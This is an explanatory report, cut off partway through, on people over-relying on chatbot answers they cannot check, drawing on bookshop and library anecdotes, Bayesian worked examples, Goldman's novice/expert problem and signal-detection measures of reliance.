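# Over-reliance on chatbot answers that users cannot check

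## What over-reliance on a chatbot is, and the bookshop case

Over-reliance on a chatbot means acting on a wrong answer from a chatbot or adopting it as one's own. Chatbots are programs built on language models that answer questions in conversation, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. This report also includes the AI summaries that search engines put above their results. Over-reliance is hardest to avoid when the person asking cannot check the answer, such as whether a shop can get a book or whether a journal article exists. Often somebody else can check, but sometimes the person who asked the chatbot does not believe them.

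A bookseller's complaint is a plain example. A customer wanted an out-of-print book that the shop could not order, and preferred an AI's answer to the bookseller's, saying the AI was "smarter than you and I". The story is second-hand, from an anonymous comment quoted in *AutoZone Worker Claims Product Is Sold Out*, an article on the car-news site Motor1. The commenter did not name the chatbot or mention checking any stock record, and the customer's side is missing.

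The article itself is about a similar quarrel at AutoZone, an American chain of car-parts shops. A worker who posts on TikTok as Mya told a customer that the shop did not carry a product. He left, then came back a few minutes later and told her that "AI told him we DO stock it".

Librarians see the same problem when patrons ask for books and articles that do not exist. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told 404 Media that borrowers had been asking him for such books since late 2022. The requests grew in the summer of 2025, after special editions of two American newspapers carried an AI-generated reading list that credited invented titles to real authors. Vergano reported in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT now generates 15 percent of its emailed reference questions, some with made-up citations. Some patrons grow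 defensive about a chatbot's recommendations when corrected, according to Alison Macrina, who directs the Library Freedom Project, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*. Others accept correction. Joanne Boisson went to a bookshop for an old French book on metaphor that ChatGPT had mentioned, learned that it did not exist, and said so in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*.

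In July 2026, a visitor to the Viridian Bookshop in Willoughby, Ohio, told the owner, Chanel Bush, that Google's AI Overview (the summary above the search results) had listed the shop as permanently closed. The visitor had been looking for bookshops a few weeks earlier and had stayed away because of the listing, according to *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed* (Weitzenkamp, 2026). Bush ran the search herself and got the same result, with an address a few doors off. When reporters from News 5 Cleveland, a television station, looked the shop up, the summary listed it as open. Bush blames the error for a drop in sales. She may be right, but nobody has published figures that separate the error's effect from the other troubles of a shop in its first year.

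These cases show that over-reliance happens in ordinary dealings, but not how often. Reports can overstate the problem, because when a chatbot is right about the shelf, the customer buys the book and nobody writes a post about it. They can also understate it, since most people who stay away from a shop they believe to be closed never report it. In Motor1's *Man Asks Autozone Worker A Question*, Antonio, another AutoZone worker, put customers' AI answers at "50/50", but said that most of the time they end in a return and sometimes they work out. That is only his impression, and "50/50" does not quite match a return most of the time.

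The library evidence has the same weakness. The Library of Virginia's 15 percent is an estimate of how many questions come from ChatGPT, not of how many answers are false or how many patrons refuse correction. According to Gizmodo, the library's Sarah Falls suggested that people do not believe librarians, but her remarks to Vergano are about wasted time and the difficulty of proving that a record does not exist. Macrina was describing early results of a survey, probably the one whose call for responses Guild (2025) passed on in *LFP - AI in Libraries Survey*. That call was open about the survey's focus on AI's potential harms. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, found library workers spending their time verifying and repairing plausible errors, but their data were 19 Reddit comments.

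One case is supported by error logs, which are firmer evidence than recollection. Adrian Holovaty's company Soundslice turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play and edit. In 2025 its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT sessions containing guitar tablature typed as plain text, which the scanner could not read. ChatGPT had been describing a Soundslice feature that did not exist. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) recounts how the company came to build it. The logs recorded what people did whether or not anyone complained, but they include only the people who acted on the false answer. Nobody knows how many others saw it and ignored it.

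### How a chatbot produces an answer

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the Web, until it can estimate which word is likely to follow any run of words. When a user types a question, the program places it after the company's standing instructions. The model then computes probabilities for the next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

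The model doesn't look anything up in that loop. When a user asks whether a particular shop can supply an out-of-print book, the model has at most traces of old web pages about the book and the shop, along with a great deal of text in which people answer similar questions. That is enough to produce a sentence that reads like an answer. *AI & Bookselling Q&A* (Gray, 2026) describes how Robert Gray, a columnist on the book trade, asked Google's AI where "this bookstore" keeps its nonfiction and got a fluent general answer about libraries.

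Many chatbots can now also search the Web before they answer. The program adds documents that match the question to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It helps a great deal with questions that some page answers correctly, but it can also cause errors, because the search may return an outdated page or the wrong page on the right company's site. An author at the IT firm CGNet had ChatGPT check every day whether Whole Foods was taking Thanksgiving orders, and every day it reported that ordering had not opened. According to CGNet's *ChatGPT*, the program had been reading the chain's general page instead of the local shop's page. A citation does not guarantee a correct answer either. Sadeddine and colleagues note that a chatbot with web search may make up an answer and attribute it to a real source, or make up the source.

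A third possibility is a connection to a live database, such as a retailer's stock system. The claim in Motor1's article that chatbots never check live inventory is too general. Intriago (2026), in *Use AI to Find a Product in Stores*, explains how to use ChatGPT to find a specific product in specific shops. However, a chatbot can find a product on a shop's website without reading the shop's stock record, and that record can be out of date.

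Any of these routes could have produced the bookshop customer's answer, and the wording would have given little indication of which one did. Asking the chatbot afterwards does not help much. Bush asked repeatedly where the false report about her shop came from and got a different source each time. A chatbot generates an explanation of its answer word by word, just as it generated the answer, and the explanation need not match what actually happened. The same caution applies to a reply that Bush found telling, in which the program described itself as a language generator that aims at "any answer" and not at a correct one.

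This is why a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one. The model writes fluently whatever the question because it was trained on vast amounts of well-formed text. Its accuracy depends on whether the relevant fact was in that text or in a retrieved page, and whether the model reproduced it faithfully. A statement that is plausible but false, or that has no support in the model's sources, is called a hallucination. SDSU Library's *What is an AI hallucination?* warns students that the tool is working as usual when it produces one, although the word suggests a malfunction.

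A chatbot can therefore present true and false information in the same form. Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023) describes an online piece that listed three scholarly publications as its sources. ChatGPT had written the list. One publication was real and two were made up, including the one that a researcher then asked the library to find. In WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026), Emilia Marcyk, a librarian at Michigan State University, said that before ChatGPT she could be fairly sure that a citation somebody sent her referred to a real work, even if it was hard to get hold of. A proper citation took some effort to produce, and people seldom went to that effort for a work that did not exist. A chatbot can now produce one with almost no effort from the user.

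The archive of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also receives requests for records that don't exist. The ICRC's *Important notice* overstates the problem when it warns that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Chatbots sometimes decline to answer or report that a search found nothing, but they do so unreliably, so a confident answer is weak evidence that there was anything to find.

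### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is an attitude towards a source, and reliance is acting on the source's answer or adopting it. The bookshop customer expressed trust by calling the AI smarter than the staff, and relied on it by holding to its answer at the counter. Trust and reliance usually go together, but someone with a low opinion of chatbots may still go to a shop one suggests because the trip is short, and someone who thinks highly of them may telephone the shop first. Evidence of one is therefore not necessarily evidence of the other. Macrina's remark that library patrons are growing more trusting of their preferred chatbot is second-hand evidence of trust. Holovaty's logs record reliance but do not show what those users thought of ChatGPT.

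Whether reliance is a mistake depends on whether the answer is correct. If the chatbot's answer is that the shop can get the book, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The shop can get the book | The shop cannot get the book |
|---|---|---|
| The customer follows the answer | Appropriate reliance: the customer orders the book | Over-reliance: the customer insists, against the bookseller's word |
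| The customer rejects the answer | Under-reliance: the customer gives up on a book the shop could have supplied | Appropriate reliance: the customer looks elsewhere |

Appropriate reliance appears twice because it means both following right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A customer who ignored every chatbot would never over-rely, but would also reject right answers, which is the error in the lower left cell. Anyone trying to reduce over-reliance has to watch for that error too.

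Under these definitions, a person who accepts a wrong answer has over-relied, even if it was reasonable to believe it. Someone who follows a source that is nearly always right has over-relied on the one occasion when it is wrong. The bookshop case counts as over-reliance only if the bookseller was right about the book, and the only evidence for that is the bookseller's word, which could be mistaken. Whom the customer should have believed is a separate question that depends on who could see the relevant facts.

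Verification means checking an answer against a source other than the chatbot. Asking the same chatbot again does not count, no matter how probing the second question is. Bush now verifies search results that mark a business as permanently closed by telephoning the business. Kristan told 404 Media that he looks for a requested title in his own library's catalogue and then in WorldCat, which covers libraries around the world. He becomes suspicious if the title is in neither, though a real zine or broadcast might also be missing from both.

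A genuine check can still miss an error. A columnist in Information Today passes on medical librarians' tip to search for the exact title in Google Scholar, but adds that hallucinated citations turn up there too. Marcyk says she cannot prove that an article does not exist, only that it is not where she would expect to find it. The bookshop customer had a different problem. Asking a bookseller is a form of verification, and by the bookseller's account it worked, but the customer ignored the result.

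Psychologists and engineers were studying this behaviour long before chatbots, in people who worked with autopilots, alarms and other automatic aids. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including what one can see for oneself. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. The terms over-reliance and under-reliance derive closely from that pair. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See separated trust as an attitude from reliance as behaviour, and argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what a system can do, rather than for more trust. They also asked how finely a person's trust distinguishes between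 a system's functions. That question is manageable for an autopilot, which has few functions. But a chatbot takes questions about French grammar and about tonight's stock in a bookshop in the same box, and a user who has found it reliable on the first can't assume it is reliable on the second.

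## Sorting questions by who can check the answer

How far to rely on a chatbot's answer depends a good deal on what would settle the question and who can check it. A bookseller can find out whether the shop has a particular book by looking at the shelf and the stock record, but a customer at home can't see either. The user should also ask whether the chatbot had any way of getting the fact, which doesn't depend on whether the user can check it. A chatbot with a live link to the shop's stock system has the fact even though the customer cannot check it, while one that works from its training data alone may lack a fact that the user could confirm in seconds.

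To sort a question, go down the left-hand column of this table, stop at the first line that fits, and read across.

| Who can check | Everyday example | Does the chatbot have access to the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| The user, cheaply | Which city appears on an album cover | Perhaps, if its training data or a page it retrieves names the city |
| The user, at a high cost | Whether a 60-page lease allows subletting | Only if the user supplies the lease |
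| Only someone else | Whether a shop has a book in stock | Only through the shop's stock data, which may be out of date |
| Nobody yet | Whether it will rain on Saturday's wedding | No, though it may find a published forecast |

The album cover example comes from *AI and Lies*, a blog post by Gabriel Doyle, a language researcher at San Diego State University. Doyle wanted to know which city was on the cover of a 2011 album by the Scottish band Mogwai. On the question-and-answer site Quora, two people had correctly answered New York, and one had linked to a street view that matched the picture. Quora had put a wrong answer, Glasgow, above theirs. It came from a bot that ran on ChatGPT. When Doyle asked for more, the bot correctly added that the band had formed in Glasgow in 1995, but falsely claimed that the picture showed a motorway junction there. Looking the junction up took a minute or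 two, but Doyle thinks few people would bother without a reason to doubt the answer. The bot was wrong about the one thing Doyle had asked, even though it was right about everything Doyle already knew, so checking the easy parts of an answer is a poor test of the rest.

An answer about the lease takes more work to check. The chatbot can quote the lease if it has the file, but otherwise it can only describe what leases usually contain. The tenant can reduce the work by asking which clause applies and reading only that clause, but may miss an exception twenty pages later.

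A customer at home can check a chatbot's answer about a shop's stock only by getting somebody else to look. If that person's answer contradicts the chatbot's, the customer has to decide which answer to believe.

The wedding question is different because nobody, including the chatbot, knows yet whether it will rain on Saturday. The couple can easily check whether the chatbot reported the weather service's forecast correctly, but that doesn't confirm that the day will be dry. If the chatbot simply says "it will stay dry", it claims more than anyone knows, even if the prediction turns out to be right.

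Who can check an answer may depend on time and place. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) gives the example of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe in the year 2130. An ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether it would happen, but anyone in the street that day will be able to see. Similarly, a customer who walks into the shop can check the shelf, though not the stockroom. Sometimes the easiest way to check an answer is to wait, or to go where one can see it for oneself.

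### When checking pays

A check is worth making when p × d × L > C, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss the user avoids by finding it in time, and C is the cost of the check. If the money has already gone, L may be close to zero however bad the mistake was.

Suppose a chatbot's answer is that a shop across town has a certain lamp. The numbers here are illustrative. There is a 20% chance that the answer is wrong, a phone call would reveal the error nine times out of ten, and a wasted trip would take 75 minutes. The call takes about three minutes and saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 75 = 13.5 minutes, so it is worth making. If the shop is round the corner and a wasted trip would take ten minutes, the call saves an average of only 1.8 minutes, which is less time than it takes, so the customer may as well go without calling.

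A tenant who asks a chatbot whether the lease allows subletting can check the answer by reading the lease, which takes three hours that the tenant values at $90. There is a 5% chance that the chatbot is wrong about the subletting clause, and the tenant, who is not a lawyer, would notice the mistake 80% of the time. If illegal subletting would cost the tenant $5,000, reading the lease saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $200 on average, which is more than the $90 of time. If the question is whether the tenant may hang pictures, and a mistake would cost $200, reading the lease saves only $8 on average. At these error and detection rates, reading the lease is worthwhile if a mistake would cost more than $2,250.

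The rule leaves out the harm done when a check rejects a right answer. For example, a librarian may fail to find a real zine in any catalogue, and the reader may give up on it. Where such false alarms are likely, the rule should add their expected harm to C.

Users probably pay too little attention to d. Google had displayed the Quora bot's answer as its highlighted result, so a user who searched for the album cover to check the bot could have seen the same answer, Glasgow, again. A check that draws on the same source as the answer has a d close to zero, so it is worth almost nothing even if it takes no effort.

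People do seem to weigh the effort of checking an answer against the harm if it is wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found in experiments that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*. That is low given how little effort a click takes, but many questions matter so little that even a click is hardly worth it. The decision can be different at work, because the person who would have to check is often not the person who would bear the loss. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (May 2026) notes that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved. It also mentions research on service workers who failed to check AI-generated content, mainly because nobody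 was paying attention to the errors.

Axios also warns that people might stop checking altogether if the tools become accurate enough. By the rule above, checking less would sometimes be sensible. If the chance of error about the lamp fell from 20% to 2%, the three-minute call would be worth making only if a wasted trip took nearly three hours. But it would be a mistake to assume that a low error rate on questions chatbots answer well also applies to a question like the shop's stock, about which the chatbot may have no information.

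### The bookshop case in numbers

The customer disputed whether the shop could get the book. Asking whether a copy is in the shop is simpler, and the same reasoning applies. The numbers are again illustrative.

If the shop has the book in 5% of requests for out-of-print books like this one, then out of 10,000 requests, it has the book in 500 and doesn't in 9,500. A chatbot with no stock data answers yes equally often in both groups. If it does so 80% of the time, it answers yes to 400 of the 500 and 7,600 of the 9,500. The shop therefore has the book in 400 of the 8,000 cases where the chatbot says yes, which is still 5%, so the customer has learned nothing about whether the book is there. The result would be the same if the chatbot answered yes every time or one time in ten, as long as the rate was equal in both groups.

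The clerk's search is different because its result depends on whether the book is there. Suppose it returns "no" 95% of the time when the book is absent and 10% of the time when it is present, perhaps because someone misshelved it or the clerk misspelled the title. Among the 10,000 requests, the clerk says no to 9,025 for absent books and 50 for books that are present. After a "no", the chance that the book is there falls to 50 in 9,075, or about 0.6%.

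Then suppose that a chatbot connected to a day-old copy of the shop's stock data answers yes. It might answer yes 90% of the time when the book is there and 15% of the time when it is not. It would then answer yes for 45 of the 50 books that the clerk missed and for about 1,354 of the 9,025 that are not there. The chance that the book is there is now 45 in 1,399, or about 3%.

| Evidence, in order | How often when the book is there | How often when it is not | Chance afterwards that it is there |
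|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without stock data: yes | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Clerk's search: no | 10% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Day-old stock feed: yes | 90% | 15% | 3% |

The ratio between the two middle columns, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. For the chatbot without stock data it is 1, so its answer doesn't change the odds. For the feed it is 6, which without the clerk's answer would have raised the chance from 5% to 24%, enough to justify a telephone call. After the clerk's "no", a source would need a ratio of about 180 to raise the chance to 50%. The feed raises it only to 3%, which might justify asking the clerk to look again but doesn't justify insisting that the book is there.

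The result depends on the 5% starting point, and nobody knows the true figure for the bookshop in the anecdote. For a popular book that the shop has half the time, the chance that it is there would be about 10% after the clerk's "no", and the feed would raise it to about 39%. That would give the customer good reason to ask for a second search. An answer from the chatbot without stock data would still leave the chance unchanged.

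The calculation also assumes that the feed's mistakes are independent of the clerk's. If the feed is a copy of yesterday's stock record and the clerk has just read today's, the most likely explanation is that somebody bought the book in between, so 3% is too high.

### Choosing between the bookseller and the chatbot

Real customers don't know these percentages. They have two sources that disagree and no independent knowledge of the matter. Goldman asked whether a novice faced with two disagreeing experts, or people who claim to be experts, can have good reason to trust one more than the other without becoming an expert too.

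Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. A question about what a shop has in stock is much more like this than like a dispute between scientists. The bookseller can look at the shelves, and a customer who knows nothing about books can still find out whether a chatbot has the shop's stock data.

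Goldman lists five kinds of evidence for judging experts: their arguments, their interests, their track records, agreement from other experts, and the judgement of people who assess experts, including through formal credentials.

Arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually cannot judge the premises. The novice can still notice when one side answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Chatbots are fluent on every subject, so fluency does not help in judging them. The bookseller can help more by turning the screen round to show the customer the stock record.

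A second source's agreement adds evidence only if that source might have disagreed had the first been wrong. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing an opinion from a thousand of these followers is no better than hearing it from the guru. The same is true of less loyal followers if they are just as likely to repeat the guru's opinion when it is false as when it is true. Goldman calls such a follower a non-discriminating reflector. Similarly, a second chatbot adds little evidence if it draws on the same web page as the first.

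Chatbots can also share weaknesses when they don't rely on the same page. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. In one group, 15 of the 18 failed the same question and mostly got the other three right. In groups where at least three models failed, the most-missed question accounted for an average of 61% of the wrong answers, compared with the 43% expected if each model's errors were random. A second chatbot's agreement is therefore some evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than an independent check such as a second bookseller's search.

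The customer appealed to credentials by saying the AI was "smarter than you and I." That may be true, since models do very well in examinations. But high marks in mathematics are not evidence that a model is right about what is on a shelf it has no data about, so the bookseller's job, though a modest credential, is the relevant one here.

Incentives are another reason to trust the bookseller's answer more than the chatbot's. A "no" costs the shop a sale, although a tired clerk may say it to avoid a search. The Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein told Axios that chatbot makers optimise for things like speed and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth. Klein has his own interest in the matter because he co-founded an AI company.

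Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Someone who cannot name the fault in an air-conditioning system can still see that it works after one repairer's visit and not after another's. But the record has to come from the right kind of question, here questions about this shop's stock. Such a record is easy to build by asking about ten titles, some of them unlikely to be in stock, and then checking the shelves. Few customers will do that, but a shop or a library could do it in an hour.

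*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply to Goldman, questions whether novices can reliably reach better judgements by assessing the experts. This is a serious objection when both sides have credentials and have studied the evidence, as in a medical controversy. It is much weaker at the shop counter, where only one of the two sources has looked at the evidence.

### When deferring is reasonable

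In many other cases, it is reasonable to accept a chatbot's answer without checking. Nobody can verify most of what they learn from other people, let alone machines. Goldman discusses two philosophers, Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, who hold that a bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to believe it, even if the hearer knows nothing about the speaker. That default does not help when two sources contradict each other, and evidence about the speaker can overturn it. In Goldman's example, a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes listens to someone describe the passing traffic. The driver has reason to believe the descriptions until he looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Finding out that a chatbot has no stock data should similarly remove a user's reason to believe what it says about stocks.

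A person who has to choose between a chatbot and an unaided guess will often do better with the chatbot. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested in late 2026 correctly answered 96–98% of 544 questions on a single try. People working alone without tools got 90.8% right on the quarter of the questions that the researchers gave them.

The models were less consistent than those scores suggest. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, 16 correct answers in all, and the top five models averaged 85.8%. The earlier scores matter more to someone who asks a question once, while this figure matters more to a company that puts similar questions to a model all day. Neither shows how often models make mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that had already caused some model to fail and gave the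 models no web search. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures, which matters little to someone asking about a book.

In a large study by public broadcasters in May and June 2025, journalists from 22 organisations in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, reported that 45% of 2,709 answers had at least one significant issue. The study is old by the standards of this technology, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited that figure in July 2026.

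The 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue, which the EBU's toolkit for developers defines as one that "could materially mislead the user". That includes a missing source or a lack of context, so the figure is not the share of answers that were wrong. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31% of answers. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%, which is closer to an error rate. Gemini raised the total, with significant issues in 76% of its answers against 30–37% for the others. In the BBC's own part of the study, which can be compared with an earlier round, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. Today's models may well do better again, but the study cannot show by how much.

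The differences between questions are more useful to someone deciding whether to check an answer. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Answers about simple, stable facts deserve more trust than answers about developing stories or matters of interpretation. The chatbots declined to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, so users could rarely rely on a refusal to tell the two kinds apart.

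The chatbot's good general record would not be enough reason for the bookshop customer to believe it over the clerk. Suppose it did have stock data and was right 95% of the time, whether or not a book was there. If the book had a 5% chance of being in stock, the chatbot's "yes" would raise that to only 50%, because wrong "yes" answers about the many absent books would be as common as correct ones about the few present books. The clerk's "no" would then lower the chance to about 10%.

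## Measuring over-reliance

Measuring over-reliance requires knowing which of the chatbot's answers are wrong, and in some disputes people disagree about that. Most researchers avoid this problem by using questions whose answers they already know and deciding in advance which ones the chatbot will get wrong.

### The standard experiment

Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, followed the usual steps. They used 30 multiple-choice questions, hard enough that students would often need help, and had commercial chatbots prepare a right and a wrong answer to each. One question was who designed Hearst Castle in California. The right answer named the architect Julia Morgan, and the wrong one credited an obscure Italian immigrant called Giancarlo Fabbroni. For each question, one of the four options matched the wrong answer, so the researchers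 could see who had accepted it.

They then assigned 196 students to groups at random. A baseline group of 76 took the quiz without AI. The other 120 saw the chatbot's answer to each question before choosing their own. The chatbot was right on 21 questions and wrong on nine, which the program picked at random. The researchers counted how often these students chose the chatbot's answer when it was right and when it was wrong.

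The students without AI got 39% of the questions right, and those with the chatbot got 68% or 69%, depending on its tone. The chatbot helped a great deal even though it was wrong on nearly a third of the questions. A better overall score does not rule out over-reliance, so the last step is to count right and wrong answers separately.

In another version of the experiment, participants answer first, then see the AI's answer and can change their own. This shows directly who gave up a right answer for a wrong one. However, people may defend an answer they have already committed to, while a customer who asks a chatbot about a book usually hasn't settled on one.

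### Follow rates, discrimination and bias

The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers that people follow, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers that they reject. Shaw and Nave (2026) found in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that participants followed 79.8% of a chatbot's wrong answers, which is the over-reliance rate, and 92.7% of its right ones, which gives an under-reliance rate of 7.3%. Both rates count only questions on which participants had opened the chat, as Shaw explained in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

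The rate at which users accept wrong answers means little without the rate at which they accept right ones. Signal detection theory, a framework used in psychology, uses both rates to measure discrimination (how well a person tells right answers from wrong ones) and bias (how readily the person accepts any answer).

The theory assumes that every answer gives the user some impression of being right. The strength of this impression follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two curves overlap. The user accepts any answer whose impression is above a certain threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the user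 leans towards accepting.

If R is the share of right answers followed and W the share of wrong answers followed, the formulas are

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ × [z(R) + z(W)]

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For Shaw and Nave's rates, z(92.7%) is 1.45 and z(79.8%) is 0.83. Discrimination is therefore about 0.62 and bias about −1.14.

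A d′ of 0.62 is low. Someone with that score who saw a right and a wrong answer side by side would pick the right one about two times in three, compared with half the time by guessing. The bias is strong, because the threshold is more than a standard deviation below the midpoint. These figures come from group averages, so they may not describe any individual participant.

The formulas don't work when someone follows all or none of the answers of one kind, because z is then infinite. That happens often when there are only a few wrong answers. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds a half to the count and one to the total. A student who followed all nine wrong answers would have a corrected rate of 9.5 out of 10, or 95%. The same paper counts a caught error as a "hit", while other researchers count an accepted right answer as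 a hit. The choice makes no difference to d′ but reverses the sign of c, so anyone comparing two studies has to check which definition each used.

Follow rates also depend on the denominator used. Pak and colleagues list "hits" of 0.64 and "false alarms" of 0.25 for the students whose chatbot had a neutral tone. These appear to be shares of all the questions. The chatbot gave right answers to 70% of the questions and wrong answers to 30%, so dividing by those shares gives follow rates of about 91% for right answers and 83% for wrong ones, close to Shaw and Nave's. For a second group, whose chatbot used polite phrases such as "with respect", the rates are about 89% and 67%.

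The paper's scores for discrimination and bias, which use formulas related to d′ and c, match the undivided shares. By these scores, the students seem fairly discerning and slightly cautious. When recalculated from the follow rates, however, d′ is about 0.4 for the neutral chatbot and 0.8 for the polite one, and both groups leaned heavily towards accepting the answers. Students still discriminated better with the polite chatbot. Pak and colleagues suggest that its wording made students pay more attention, since they reported more mental effort, though the novelty of a polite machine might have had the same effect.

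### Why fewer acceptances can be worse

Suppose a user follows a chatbot's answers at Shaw and Nave's rates and otherwise works the question out alone, with a 60% chance of being right whatever the chatbot's answer was. The user's score depends on the model's accuracy, a, and the user's own accuracy, u:

score = a × [R + (1 − R) × u] + (1 − a) × (1 − W) × u

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent formula. With a model that is right 90% of the time, this user scores 88.6%, less than the 90% they would get by always following it. With a model that is right half the time, the user scores 54.6%, more than the 50% they would get by always following it but less than the 60% they would get by ignoring it.

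This table compares that user with some others. The last two users are hypothetical.

| User | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Score with a 90% accurate model | Score with a 50% accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Never follows | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Follows at Shaw and Nave's rates | 92.7% | 79.8% | 88.6% | 54.6% |
| Is stricter but discriminates no better | 62.2% | 37.8% | 80.1% | 61.1% |
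| Catches more errors and accepts as many right answers | 92.7% | 50% | 90.4% | 63.5% |

The stricter user has the same d′ of 0.62 but no bias either way. Their over-reliance rate is lower by more than half, which would look like a success in a report that gave only that figure. But with the good model, this user scores 8.5 points lower because they also reject many right answers. With the poor model, being stricter raises the score. The user in the last row scores higher with both models because they are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

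For the user with Shaw and Nave's rates, ignoring the chatbot is the best of the first three policies if the model is right less than about 56% of the time, and always following it is best if the model is right more than about 81% of the time. Between those points, the user does best by judging which answers to follow. The exact figures depend on what counts as following. If it only means giving the same final answer as the chatbot, anyone who rejects a right answer must be wrong, and the user's scores fall to 84.6% and 52.4%. The comparison with always following still has the same result.

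People can also reject AI advice too often. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks such as identifying skin cancer, faked videos and fake hotel reviews. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4, as low as with Pak and colleagues' neutral chatbot, but a bias of about +0.6, towards rejecting the AI's answer. On the hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%, so accepting its answers more often would have helped.

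These results are compatible with Shaw and Nave's. Berger and colleagues looked only at cases of disagreement, and the AI gave a label or a probability, which may be easier to dismiss than a fluent paragraph. But the results also mean that a remedy that makes people accept fewer AI answers could help in one setting and do harm in another. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore treats over-reliance as an acceptance threshold that is too lenient for the stakes.

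### What happens before people rely on an answer

A follow rate measures how often people follow a chatbot's answers, but not why. The bookshop customer stuck with the chatbot's answer even after hearing from someone who could check it. Another customer might never have doubted the answer, and a third might have doubted it but thought a telephone call too much trouble. An experiment that records only final answers would score all three the same, although they would need different kinds of help.

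Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate scepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and reliance. Any of the three can occur without the others. For example, a person can reject an answer without having found anything wrong with it. The researchers also recommend recording attempts at verification separately from successes.

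A table of 18 studies shows what each one examined. All 18 examined reliance, but only six also examined verification, two also examined scepticism, and the other ten examined reliance alone. In many of the experiments, researchers tried to make people more sceptical or more willing to check the answer, then measured only whether they relied on it less. If reliance fell, the researchers could not tell which of the earlier steps had changed, and if it did not, they could not tell at which step the attempt had failed.

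Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish doubts prompted by an answer, such as one that contradicts itself, from doubts about a whole category of question. A customer who distrusts anything a chatbot says about a shop's stock, however sensible it sounds, has the second kind. This kind could be especially useful when a wrong answer reads exactly like a right one. But none of the studies compared a risky category with a safer one, so there is no direct evidence that people are more careful with riskier categories.

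One way to see more of the process is to record what people do while they work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people, mostly students, who used a chatbot with planted errors for three tasks:

- In a quiz, they ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in the desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The over-reliance score was based on how much worse they did with it.
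- They summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot had slipped in 11 errors, such as that sneezing flushes out cells, where the article had "particulates". The score was the share of the errors that survived in the summary.
- They planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that gave 20 pieces of false information, including invented places and wrong admission prices. The score was again the share that survived.

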